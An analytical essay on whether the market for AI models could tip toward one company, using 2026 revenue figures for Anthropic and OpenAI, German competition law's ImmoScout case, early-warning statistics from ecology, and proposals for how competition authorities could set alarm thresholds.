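The full calculation for AI requires a model of how users affect quality, but revenue gives the market share that the calculation would have to explain. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic's revenue rose from $9 billion to $65 billion over that period. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, calculates about $71 billion for the end of September and reports $81 billion for the end of October. EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, puts OpenAI at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier.

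| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | $9 billion | about $21 billion | 30% |
| August | $65 billion | about $40 billion | 62% |
| End of September | about $71 billion | about $50 billion | 59% |
| Latest figures (October and November) | $81 billion | about $50 billion | 62% |

OpenAI had the initial advantage in Katz and Shapiro's definition of tipping, but it did not pull away. Anthropic had less than half of OpenAI's revenue and then overtook it. Any network effects that favoured OpenAI were therefore too weak to outweigh whatever drew customers to Anthropic.

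Anthropic might now be pulling away. It added $10 billion of annualized revenue in October, while OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. But one month is little evidence, and a 62% share can be explained without network effects. In the console model, a difference in production costs was enough to give the leader 59% when network effects were weak.

These figures are also unstable. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees, so a single strong month raises the total considerably. Its actual revenue for the September quarter, annualized, was $68 billion. OpenAI's reported figure changed even more, from nearly $70 billion on 29 September (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*) to $50 billion nine days later (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The earlier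 figure would have put the two companies level at the end of September, so the correction alone raised Anthropic's share by about eight percentage points.

A count of users would probably put OpenAI first. It serves around a billion people and earns no more than about $50 a year from each. By contrast, companies pay an average of just under $75 a month for each employee who uses Claude for work other than coding, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Consumer chat could tip to one company while AI companies still competed for business customers, and a single industry-wide market share would hide this. An analyst should calculate shares of users and revenue separately for each kind of product.

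There is some evidence that business customers still choose models on quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the June quarter to the September quarter, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown to a period when customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. If he is right about the models, Anthropic's size did not protect it when quality slipped, whereas with a strong network effect it would have.

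### Growing without much effort

In 2021 ProMarket, an antitrust publication at the University of Chicago, proposed a test that needs no model of the market. Once a market has tipped, the winner keeps gaining users without working hard for them. An analyst therefore looks for a company whose user numbers keep rising after it sharply reduces its efforts to attract them. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model predicts a similar drop in effort after one firm has won.

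This avoids some problems with standard measures of market power. Users of digital services often pay nothing, so prices are of little use as a measure, and it is unclear whether to measure a search engine's output in searches, visitors or advertisements. Waiting until a firm has a monopoly share doesn't help either, because the market has visibly tipped by then.

Prices can still give a first clue that a market is tipping. In 1998 the internet provider AOL raised its subscription price and kept gaining subscribers. A company can also raise its price indirectly by giving away less, as Adobe did in 2016 when it shortened its design software's free trial from 30 days to 7. But a company may raise prices to recover money it has already invested, so ProMarket puts more weight on spending. In 2021 Spotify was paying celebrities for exclusive podcasts, which suggested that podcast distribution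 had not yet tipped.

The test requires spending figures for individual products, which company accounts often leave out. Apple's total marketing budget, for example, does not show how much it spends on marketing the App Store. ProMarket suggests that authorities demand the budgets and hiring records of the team behind a product. If the App Store team were hiring mostly app reviewers and few marketers, it would probably be maintaining demand more than expanding it. For Google Search, effort includes payments that bring in traffic but excludes costs that rise with use. An authority needs these data from only one company, whereas a normal market investigation also needs data from all of that company's competitors.

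The test's main weakness is that it can detect a tipping point only after a company has passed it, because effort falls only once demand has begun to grow by itself. It can also miss a dominant company that spends heavily to keep rivals out, for instance by paying to be the default on people's phones.

For AI, the definition of effort should also include research spending and the pace of new releases. The test's main categories are marketing and content, but developers win customers largely by building better models. A developer whose new model spread by word of mouth would seem to have made little effort if only those categories counted.

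By this wider measure, Anthropic was still working hard to win and keep customers in late 2026. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. This is Anthropic's own comparison, and the saving could come from the model using fewer tokens at an unchanged list price. Still, Anthropic would have had less reason to pass the saving on if it could keep its customers without trying. Ehsan reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the June quarter to a loss of $567 million in the September quarter. Revenue rose by 47% between the two quarters, so operating costs must have risen by about 66%. Those costs include the chips that serve existing customers, so they are only a rough guide to effort. A proper test would compare each product's monthly sales and marketing budget with its growth in users.

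OpenAI's revenue did not grow between the end of September and the end of November, so it fails the test's first condition when measured by revenue. It could still be gaining non-paying users.

A shortage of chips could produce a false alarm. A developer with more customers than it can serve might raise prices, reduce free use and stop advertising, which would make it look like a company that had won the market. If its rivals were doing the same, a shortage would be the better explanation.

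### The German law against hindering rivals' network effects

Both economic methods test for the consequences of network effects, whatever their cause. German legislators targeted only conduct that makes tipping more likely.

Germany's economics ministry commissioned the study behind the law, and Haucap, Kerber and colleagues (2019) summarize it in *Modernizing the Law on Abuse of Market Power in the Digital Age*. They recommended banning platforms with superior market power from obstructing multi-homing or switching where this could help a market tip. The ban might sometimes stop harmless conduct, but they considered that mistake less serious than allowing a market to tip, because tipping is so hard to reverse. They also wanted companies to be able to defend conduct that makes a service more efficient.

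Section 20(3a) of the German Competition Act, which took effect in January 2021, covers companies with superior market power in a network or a market that brings together different groups of users. Superior market power is a clear advantage over competitors, even if it falls short of dominance. The section applies when such a company hinders competitors from building their own network effects and thereby creates a serious risk of significantly restricting "competition on the merits", meaning competition through better or cheaper products.

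In the first case, ImmoScout, Germany's leading property website, offered estate agents 10% off their monthly fee if they listed properties there first. According to Hausfeld's *First practical experiences with the private enforcement of the German 'tipping paragraph'*, agents had to list 95% of their properties exclusively on ImmoScout for the first seven days. The two lawyers who wrote it represented Immowelt, the competitor that sued. Clifford Chance's *First Application of the New German Prohibition on Platform Market Tipping* (2021) mentions the 95% condition only for a second discount, which required agents to put nearly all their properties on ImmoScout but left them free to advertise elsewhere too. The court allowed the second discount.

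Immowelt showed that 56% of all contacts between customers and agents took place within seven days of a property's first appearance. Agents also took down 30% of ImmoScout's listings in that time. If contacts follow the same pattern on every site, an agent who met the 95% condition kept about 53% of its potential contacts away from other websites. With fewer new listings, those websites would attract fewer visitors, and agents would have less reason to pay for them. Immowelt also showed that its bookings fell in the three months after the discount began.

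The Berlin Regional Court banned the discount in April 2021. ImmoScout then lowered the exclusive share to 75% but doubled the period to 14 days, and the court banned that version in December. Next, ImmoScout let agents switch the obligation off and on again. In February 2022 the court banned this too, partly because the option might tempt undecided agents to try the discount and stay with it.

Meanwhile ImmoScout had appealed against the first ban. On 11 February 2022 the Berlin appeal court announced that it intended to reject the appeal, and ImmoScout withdrew it. Frontier Economics' *First final judgement based on new tipping paragraph in German competition law* confirms that the withdrawal made the first ban final.

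The appeal court's reasoning comes closest to a legal definition of tipping. In the court's view, a company's conduct must threaten to set off a self-reinforcing dynamic that could end in a lasting near-monopoly. The market need not have started to tip, but a forecast that the company will become dominant is not enough. To separate obstruction from ordinary competition, a judge can ask whether the conduct would make business sense if it did not hinder anyone. The judges concluded that ImmoScout's discount served only to keep agents from using competing sites for a time.

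This standard is not settled. The appeal court never issued a full judgment, and the Regional Court applied a weaker test less than two weeks later. That court considered such markets always at risk and saw no need to ask whether a self-reinforcing dynamic had begun.

Section 20(3a) fits some AI products better than others. A developer that rents its model to businesses has customers on only one side of the market, so a German court might not apply the law. The law would more clearly apply to a chatbot that connects users with advertisers or merchants. The closest equivalent to ImmoScout's discount would be a lower price for merchants that let only one company's agent place orders. A discount that left merchants free to work with other agents would look more like the one the court allowed.

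The ImmoScout case also suggests assessing any exclusive deal by comparing the exclusive period with the time in which the product earns most of its value. The median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks, so two weeks of exclusivity would cover more than a quarter of a typical leading model's time in first place.

### How many models customers use

Multi-homing is central to the German law but is not part of the console model. The most detailed public evidence on multi-homing in AI comes from *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), which uses daily data from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection.

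Four popular applications, two for coding and two for chat, used a mix of models. In the coding applications, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used most, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several other models had substantial use. New models gained most of their initial users within a few weeks. This looks like a market in which a leader could lose its position quickly.

But other results suggest that customers don't always move to the best model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of its predecessor fell, but use of other companies' models showed no obvious change. Claude also kept its customers at $3 per million input tokens, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on one coding test (72.9%, against 60.4% for Claude without extended reasoning). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the test missed, a stronger brand, or closer integration with coding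 tools. Keeping customers through such strengths would be ordinary competition, but closer integration could become a form of lock-in.

OpenRouter's data probably overstate multi-homing, because the service attracts customers who want access to many models. The data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. An application's total cannot show whether each person uses several models or different people each use one. The data are also more than a year and a half old, from when OpenRouter handled only about $200,000 of sales a day. They show that multi-homing is practical for software developers, but not how common it is among the customers who bring in most of the revenue in 2026.

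Ehsan reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. An authority could ask each of these customers every year what share of its AI budget goes to its largest supplier. If the typical share rose from 60% to 90%, competition would be weakening even if Anthropic and OpenAI kept the same market shares.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

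In the model, the console market tipped because several conditions held at once. The table compares consoles with two kinds of AI product on each condition. The entries for AI are judgements, and those for personal agents are especially uncertain.

| Condition | Game consoles | Models that businesses rent | Personal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users improve the product | Yes, through games | Weakly, through data | Possibly, through merchants |
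| Customers choose one supplier | Assumed in the model | Often not | Probably, once an agent knows them well |
| Buyers have to guess who will win | Yes | Rarely | More often, if moving is hard |
| Scale gives an advantage | Some | A large one | A large one |

Expectations mattered for consoles because a buyer was stuck with the choice for years. A business that can send its next request to a different model doesn't much need to predict who will lead in 2028, but it would need to think further ahead before rebuilding its software around one developer's tools.

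The bigger difference is scale. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur about half of this by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. Few rivals could match that spending, but it isn't a network effect, in which users make a product better for one another. Removing only network effects from a model of the AI market might therefore hardly change the leader's share, and a dangerous lead could pass the test.

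An analyst could use the same subtraction as Dubé and colleagues but instead remove the link between a developer's revenue and its next model. The earlier equation for the lead multiplier illustrates this roughly. With reinvestment at 0.30 and catch-up at 0.20, a lead of 10 points grows to about 21 points in eight quarters, but without reinvestment it shrinks to less than 2. The difference of almost 20 points is the part of the lead due to reinvestment.

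A real estimate would need to establish how far a developer's compute depends on its sales. Anthropic's compute may depend only weakly on its sales in the short run. Mowshowitz reports that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, enough to pay for more than three years of compute at its third-quarter spending rate. But investors may have supplied that money because of Anthropic's sales, so its compute could still depend on them indirectly.

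### Memory, agents and bundling

Switching providers may become harder as people move from chatbots to personal agents, which shop, book and send messages for them. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have released consumer agents since mid-2026. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) warns that one or a few companies could come to control what people buy and which news they see. Colville bases this argument on incentives and does not measure how many people are already locked in.

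An agent's memory of its user could lock customers in. Suppose that teaching a new agent one's habits and contacts takes ten hours, and that a better agent would save an extra five minutes a week. It would take 120 weeks to recover the time spent switching, and another company would probably have released something better still long before then. Many people would sensibly keep the agent they had. Revenue would then follow quality less closely, as it does with any locked-in customers.

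Lock-in from an agent's memory of its user is not a network effect, because that memory does not become more useful when others join. By itself, this lock-in would tend to freeze market shares, whoever was ahead. It could still encourage tipping if everyone adopted agents at about the same time, because an early advantage would then last. It would also make expectations matter again, because someone who expected to keep an agent for ten years would want one from a company likely to survive.

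Merchants could add a true network effect. If shops and airlines built connections only to the most popular agent, that agent could do more for its users and would attract more of them. Its users would attract merchants, just as the PlayStation's owners attracted games. An economist could then use the console model almost unchanged, with connected merchants in place of games. The effect would be weak if merchants used a common standard that worked with every agent, or if agents could use ordinary websites as people do.

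Bundling gives some companies an advantage from the start. Colville's article lists 29 Google and 18 Microsoft products that surround the companies' AI assistants, from operating systems and browsers to email and calendars. Many of these products steer people towards the company's own services. An assistant that is already on someone's phone and can read their email needs little advertising. ProMarket's test might therefore flag Google's agent for growing without effort, even if the growth came from Google's older monopolies and the market for agents had not tipped.

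The German law would do little to prevent this. It does not give a rival the right to connect its agent to Gmail or Windows, and a company could argue that linking its own products makes business sense regardless of the effect on competitors. A contract that stopped phone makers from installing a second agent would be much easier to challenge, because it would directly hinder multi-homing.

Consumer agents are only a few months old, so there is still time to collect a baseline. The most useful figures would be how many people regularly use agents from two companies, how many people who switch agents can take their old agent's memory with them, and how many merchants support only one agent.

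## Whether statistics can warn before the threshold

Antitrust tests for tipping either require a detailed model of the market or detect tipping only after it has happened. Ecologists and climate scientists have tried looking for signs that a system is losing its ability to recover, such as a forest that takes longer to grow back after each drought. This method doesn't require a model or a known cause.

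As a system nears a threshold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. A ball in a bowl behaves this way if someone keeps nudging it while the bowl gradually becomes shallower. The ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom, so new nudges arrive before the old ones have worn off. As a result, the ball wanders further, and each position is more like the one before.

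A lead in AI would behave in the same way as the lead multiplier *m*, the factor by which it grows or shrinks each quarter, approached 1. Let the lead be one company's score minus another's, measured from its usual level, and let each quarter's luck have standard deviation *s*. Luck this quarter does not depend on the lead last quarter, so the variance *V* of the lead satisfies

*V* = *m*²*V* + *s*², which gives *V* = *s*²/(1 − *m*²).

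The correlation between successive leads equals *m*. Leads fade more slowly as *m* rises, and they stop fading when *m* reaches 1. Raising *m* from 0.85 to 0.95 increases the variance from 3.6 *s*² to 10.3 *s*² and the time a lead takes to halve from 4.3 quarters to 13.5.

In principle, an analyst could watch the correlation climb towards 1 without measuring how much a leader reinvests or how fast its rivals copy it.

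### How many readings it would take

With *n* readings, the standard error of the estimated correlation is roughly √((1 − *m*²)/*n*). For 12 quarterly readings and a true *m* of 0.85, this is about 0.15, which is the distance from 0.85 to 1. Three years of data are therefore not enough to distinguish a lead that halves in about a year from one that never fades.

To put two standard errors between *m* and 1, an analyst needs

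*n* = 4(1 + *m*)/(1 − *m*)

readings. When *m* is 0.85, that is about 49 quarters, or more than 12 years. A series that began with GPT-4's release in March 2023 would be long enough in 2035.

| Multiplier *m* | Time for a lead to halve | Variance of the lead | Quarters needed to tell *m* from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4.3 quarters | 3.6 *s*² | 49 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 quarters | 5.3 *s*² | 76 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 quarters | 10.3 *s*² | 156 |

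These figures are rough because the standard error formula becomes unreliable near 1. They also assume that *m* stays constant throughout the series, which is hard to believe given METR's finding that one company's pace of progress had nearly doubled.

Taking readings more often hardly helps. A quarterly multiplier of 0.85 is a monthly multiplier of about 0.947, for which the formula gives 148 months, again just over 12 years. The series has to be long compared with the time a lead takes to fade. With four independent pairs of companies, each pair would need only about 12 quarters of data, but the gaps between one leader and four followers are not independent, because they all widen when the leader releases a new model.

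Small samples also make the danger look smaller than it is. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, cite an approximate bias of −(1 + 3*m*)/*n* in estimates of *m*. With 12 readings and a true *m* of 0.85, the bias is about −0.30, so the average estimate would be around 0.55. An analyst who relied on that estimate would think that leads halve in little more than one quarter.

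Sørbye and colleagues warn that this formula is too crude for short series and base their own correction on simulations. With 15 readings, their correction turns estimates above 0.5 into values close to 1. It removes nearly all of the average bias but scatters the estimates more, and their typical error rises slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29.

Newer methods need even more data. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) tests whether variance is rising at the accelerating rate expected near a threshold. In all 100 simulations of one system, the method gave a warning before the threshold. But it used 100 readings at each setting of the changing condition, and it needs eight settings before it can start. That is 800 readings, or 200 years of quarterly data.

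### The electric-vehicle market

The closest application to a market is a study of used cars. In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) used daily figures from Auto Trader, the UK's largest car-selling website, to track the share of advert views that went to electric vehicles from the start of 2018 to July 2023. Petrol and diesel cars dominated the market, so a slower return to normal after a burst of interest in electric cars would mean their dominance was weakening.

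They subtracted the long-term trend and calculated the variance and the correlation between successive days over a moving two-year window. Both rose. On a scale where 1 means a rise at every step and 0 means no trend, the correlation scored 0.76 and the variance 0.89. When they shuffled the daily data 10,000 times, as strong a trend in correlation appeared in 1.6% of the shuffles.

Boulton and colleagues also measured how long interest in electric cars took to fall three quarters of the way back after each of five events: two government announcements about banning new petrol cars, a fuel shortage and two jumps in fuel prices. This took more than six times as long after the price jump of June 2022 as after the announcement of November 2020.

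The recovery times are suggestive, but five events are too few to test for a trend, as Boulton and colleagues acknowledge. The events also differ. An announcement is over in a day, but fuel can stay expensive for weeks, which may be why interest lasted longer in 2022. The bursts of interest themselves raise the variance and the correlation, although both still rose significantly after the researchers filtered out the bursts. When they divided the adverts by price, most of the trends were no longer significant.

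A later study from the same university covers car sales in 32 countries from 2016 to 2023. It concludes that Europe and China have passed the threshold and that the decline of combustion engines there is effectively irreversible, according to newmobility.news' *The point of no return* (2026). Tim Lenton, who worked on both studies, says in CIR Magazine's *Europe and China hit 'tipping point' in shift to EVs* that the team has found such signals "for the first time in market data".

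The car data suit the method much better than data on AI leads do. Public interest in a type of car returns to normal within days or weeks, so five and a half years contain many recoveries. A lead with a multiplier of 0.85 would halve only about five times in the same period. An AI analyst could get comparable data from each model's daily share of use on a marketplace such as OpenRouter, but would then have to show that these shares carry any information about the lead itself.

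### False alarms and missed warnings

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested whether hive temperature, a convenient daily measure, can stand in for the health of a honeybee colony. They used temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy. Mites infested five of the hives, which eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five almost free of mites.

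Mathematical models of a bee colony show critical slowing down before a collapse. But in simulations with frequent readings, the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days, whereas mites can destroy a colony within one or two years. One year of data gave no lasting signal at any sampling frequency.

In the real hives, variance and correlation often rose before a collapse, but they often rose in healthy hives too. Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator by how often it ranked a hive that later collapsed above one that survived, so guessing would score 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 with daily data and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes, and correlation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature did best, at 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few to rank the indicators firmly, but the result is a reason to check whether the size of a gap is a better predictor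 than its fluctuations.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by testing the method only on systems that collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so only chance could push the population below that size, and 266 simulations collapsed. Before these collapses, variance and correlation tended to rise more than they did in the simulations as a whole. A streak of bad luck long enough to destroy a population produces successive values that are similar and increasingly extreme, which looks like critical slowing down.

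The same mistake would be easy to make with markets. Someone who examined only markets known to have tipped, such as web search, could find rising correlation in many of them and conclude that the method works. A fair test would start with markets that once looked likely to tip, including those that several companies still share.

Variance can also rise because the shocks have grown. If *s* doubles, the variance quadruples, a bigger increase than raising *m* from 0.85 to 0.95 would cause. This could be happening in AI, where the record score has risen more than twice as fast since September 2024 as it did before. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always produce these signals but never tip.

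The opposite error is to treat a lack of warning signals as reassurance. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, analyse systems with many dimensions, only one of which is losing stability. If the available measure mixes that dimension with stable ones, fluctuations in the stable ones can hide the warning until the system is very close to the threshold.

Errors in test scores also lower the measured correlation between one quarter's gap and the next. Each score on Epoch AI's index has a 90% interval four or five points wide, so the measurement error in the gap between two companies has a standard deviation of about two points. If each quarter's luck also has a standard deviation of two points, and the measurement errors are new each quarter, a true multiplier of 0.85 would produce a measured correlation of only about 0.67, even in a very long series.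 The bias from small samples would lower it further.

### Slow drift, chance and rapid change

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can tip. Conditions can drift slowly until the old state is no longer stable. Random fluctuations can push a system out of a state that is still stable. Conditions can also change too fast for the system to keep up, even though it could have kept up with the same change at a slower pace.

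Critical slowing down can warn of a threshold only when conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers. The system then stays close to its usual state while its recovery weakens, so an observer has time to measure the change. In AI, such slow drift would mean that *m* rose from 0.85 to 1 over decades, as leaders became slightly better at reinvesting each year.

When chance pushes a lead past the threshold, there is no such warning, because *m* does not have to change. Suppose that *m* is 0.85, that each quarter's luck has a standard deviation of three points, and that investors abandon any follower more than 10 points behind. If luck follows a normal distribution, one company's lead over another will exceed 10 points in about 4% of quarters. The follower then loses its funding, even though leads had been fading as fast as ever.

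Some indicators do not depend on slow recovery. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called flickering, in which a system switches back and forth between two stable states before settling in one. OpenAI and Anthropic have traded first place several times, but mostly while close to level. Flickering would look more like one company clearly dominating for a while, and then the other.

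Rapid change can also cause tipping while *m* stays at 0.85. Suppose a follower closes 15% of the gap each quarter while the leader adds one point to it. The gap settles at 1/0.15, or about 6.7 points, and the follower keeps its investors. If the leader adds two points a quarter instead, the gap rises toward 13.3 points and passes 10 in the ninth quarter. The follower recovers at the same rate in both cases, so measuring the recovery rate would not distinguish them.

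In a simple model of tipping through rapid change, *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) finds that variance and correlation do rise, but only some time after the change is fastest. Such a signal might help someone explain what had happened, but it would leave little time to respond.

Rapid change seems the most likely of the three for AI, because automated research could raise the returns to reinvestment within a few quarters. A change in one system can also tip another. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) finds that when a slow system tips and pushes a faster one over its threshold, the warning typically lasts only about as long as the first system takes to tip. If research became automated over a year and then tipped the market, years of earlier market data would give little extra warning.

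Crossing a threshold does not always make the outcome final. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) note in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that quick action can rescue a slow-moving system, such as a coral reef, after it has started to tip. A lead with a multiplier of 1.05 takes more than three years to double, so a competition authority might still have time to bring the multiplier back below 1, but it would not have time if the multiplier were much higher.

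### Recovery after a large shock

The time a system takes to recover from a single large shock can reveal more than years of small fluctuations. Global Tipping Points (2023) describes measuring this recovery time after a known event as an alternative to tracking correlation in social systems. Field evidence from ecology supports this approach. *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* reports that plants took longer to recover where flooding was more severe, and favours direct measures of recovery over variance and correlation.

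If a shock opens a gap of *x*₀ and a gap of *xₖ* remains after *k* quarters, then an estimate of the multiplier is

*m* ≈ (*xₖ*/*x*₀)^(1/*k*).

Suppose a release opens a gap of 20 points, when luck usually moves the gap by two points a quarter. With an *m* of 0.85, about 10.4 points would remain after a year, give or take 3.2. The estimate of *m* would then usually fall between 0.77 and 0.91. A year of readings after a very large shock would therefore be more informative than three years of ordinary readings. If the gap were only 10 points, the range would widen to between 0.67 and 0.96.

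The industry provides several kinds of shock, though each can mislead.

| Shock | What to time | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Major release | Weeks until a rival matches the new score | The leader replacing its own model first |
| Supply cut | Weeks until the affected developer regains its share of use | Contracts that kept customers from leaving |
| Price war | Weeks until shares return to normal after prices settle | Prices that never return to their old level |

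Shocks also need to be of similar size for recovery rates to be comparable. *Evidence for 'critical slowing down' in seagrass* found that large clearings in one zone recovered faster than small ones in a harsher zone, and that one large disturbance did more harm than smaller ones covering the same total area. By analogy, an analyst should not compare a rival's recovery from a minor update with its recovery from a new generation of models.

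OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how this would work. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's best public model was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index. Astra then scored 169, which put OpenAI 6.5 points ahead. On 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, ending OpenAI's new lead within ten weeks and putting Anthropic five points ahead.

We can infer almost nothing about the multiplier, *m*, from that recovery, even though it looks very fast. After ten weeks, a 6.5-point lead should be about 5.7 points if *m* is 0.85 and about 7.0 if *m* is 1.10. That 1.3-point difference is small compared with the 11.5 points by which Anthropic's release moved the gap. The case does show that a lead of this size did not prevent the closest rival from responding.

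The same shock may also appear in revenue data. Anthropic's share of combined Anthropic and OpenAI revenue fell from 62% in August to 59% at the end of September, then returned to 62% in the latest figures. If Astra caused the dip, Anthropic recovered within about two months. But a correction to OpenAI's reported revenue moved this share by about eight points, so a three-point dip could easily be an error.

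It also matters which company is recovering. Anthropic had the larger revenue, so its quick recovery could reflect a strong leader rather than a healthy market. It would be worrying if the leader kept recovering quickly from its rivals' releases while the rivals took longer and longer to recover from the leader's. An analyst should therefore measure the leader's recovery times separately from its rivals'.

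The longer record of releases does not show rivals slowing down. They took about a year to pass GPT-4, but from then until June 2026 the lead passed from one company to another about once every three months. GPT-4 may have been an unusually large shock, and many of the later leads were small, so the comparison exaggerates how much faster rivals have become. It also covers only the companies that reached first place, so it would miss a follower that had stopped recovering altogether.

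## Turning indicators into alarms

An analyst who tracks compute, test scores, contracts, hiring and revenue can usually find one measure that looks alarming and another that looks fine. People who already want to restrain a company will cite the alarming one, and the company's lawyers will cite the reassuring one. To avoid that argument, an authority has to decide beforehand which measures count, what values set off an alarm and how it will respond.

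### What to fix in advance

Every indicator should be tied to a particular feedback loop, because a response that weakens one loop may do nothing to another. Sharing user data, for example, would barely slow a leader whose advantage comes from spending its revenue on chips. The table shows how specific an alarm needs to be, though its thresholds are only examples.

| Loop | Alarm | Data | First response |
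|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue pays for compute | One developer takes over 70% of the leading developers' revenue growth for three quarters in a row | Company accounts, every quarter | Demand revenue and spending for each product |
| AI speeds up AI research | The leader's advantage over the third-best developer, in months, doubles within a year, counting unreleased models | Government testers, every quarter | Send in outside evaluators |
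| Customers get locked in | The typical large customer spends over 80% of its AI budget with one supplier | Competition authority's survey, every year | Review exclusive contracts and discounts |
| Scarce chips go to the leaders | Two developers use over half of the chips installed that year | Orders to cloud companies, every half-year | Check whether smaller developers can still rent chips |

The rule also has to specify the dataset and how to handle revisions. When Epoch AI stopped double-counting Oracle's chips, the hyperscalers' measured share of compute rose by about four percentage points, although ownership of the chips had not changed.

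Competition law traditionally relies on market share, and a share above some threshold can make a company legally dominant. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, point out that digital products change every few months, so today's share may be a poor predictor of next year's. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, adds that shares can shift abruptly because products are free, switching is easy and customers can use several competing products at once.

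Even current market shares are hard to establish for AI models. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic, and concludes that comparable data for the whole market are difficult to get. Turnover leaves out free use, for instance, and downloads of an open-weight model don't show how much anyone runs it. Thomas argues that without reliable shares, an authority has to define the market, measure it and judge a company's power in a single analysis. That may be the best way to decide a case, but the drawback for an alarm is that it leaves a lot of room for judgement.

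### Aoki's dashboard and the problem of weights

*Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard of six indices. They measure companies' market power, how easily new companies can enter and grow, the pace of innovation, changes in companies' market positions, how easily customers can switch, and who can get chips and other strategic inputs. Aoki, an economist at Japan's competition authority, designed the dashboard with AI as the main example. It covers more than market share does, and most of the measures in use for AI fit somewhere in it. For example, a change of leader is a change in market position, and compute is a strategic input.

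Aoki says the weights on the six indices differ across technologies and over time. This is sensible, since access to chips matters more for training a model than for building an app. But the choice of weights can determine the result. The example below uses invented numbers, and 100 is the most worrying score.

| Index | Score | Weight if inputs matter most | Weight if innovation matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
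| Market power | 60 | 10% | 10% |
| Entry and scaling | 80 | 30% | 10% |
| Innovation | 20 | 10% | 30% |
| Market mobility | 20 | 10% | 30% |
| Switching | 30 | 10% | 10% |
| Access to strategic inputs | 90 | 30% | 10% |
| Weighted total | 50 with equal weights | 64 | 38 |

If the alarm goes off at 60, an authority that gives the most weight to chips and entry will act, while one that gives the most weight to innovation will see a healthy market. An authority that chose its weights after seeing the scores could justify either decision.

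One solution is to publish each index's weight before the data arrive and change the weights only on fixed dates. A simpler one is to give each index its own alarm instead of combining the scores. In an average, rapid innovation can cancel out a severe shortage of chips, even though the shortage may end the innovation two years later. Separate alarms avoid this but go off more often.

### How often an alarm would be right

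Suppose that in any given year there is a 5% chance that a market is really approaching a point of no return. An indicator catches 80% of the real cases and misfires in 20% of the others. If *p* is the chance of a real approach, *s* the fraction of real cases caught and *f* the misfire rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19) = 17%.

Among 100 such years, about five would be dangerous, and the indicator would detect four of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 19 of the 95 safe years, so only four of its 23 alarms would be correct. The table compares this with other rules.

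| Rule | Real cases caught | Misfires in safe years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Either of two independent indicators | 96% | 36% | 12% |
| Both of two independent indicators | 64% | 4% | 46% |
| Both of two indicators that nearly always agree | 78% | 18% | 18% |
| One better indicator | 80% | 5% | 46% |

In the fourth row, the second indicator repeats the first one 90% of the time. That could easily happen with AI, because a developer's electricity use, cloud bill and number of chips all track its compute. Three alarms based on them are hardly better than one. Alarms based on compute and customer switching would be more independent, though a boom in demand could still set off both.

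The last row shows that reducing misfires from 20% to 5% helps as much as adding a second independent indicator, and the authority still catches 80% of real cases. Improving the data may therefore be a better use of resources than adding more indicators.

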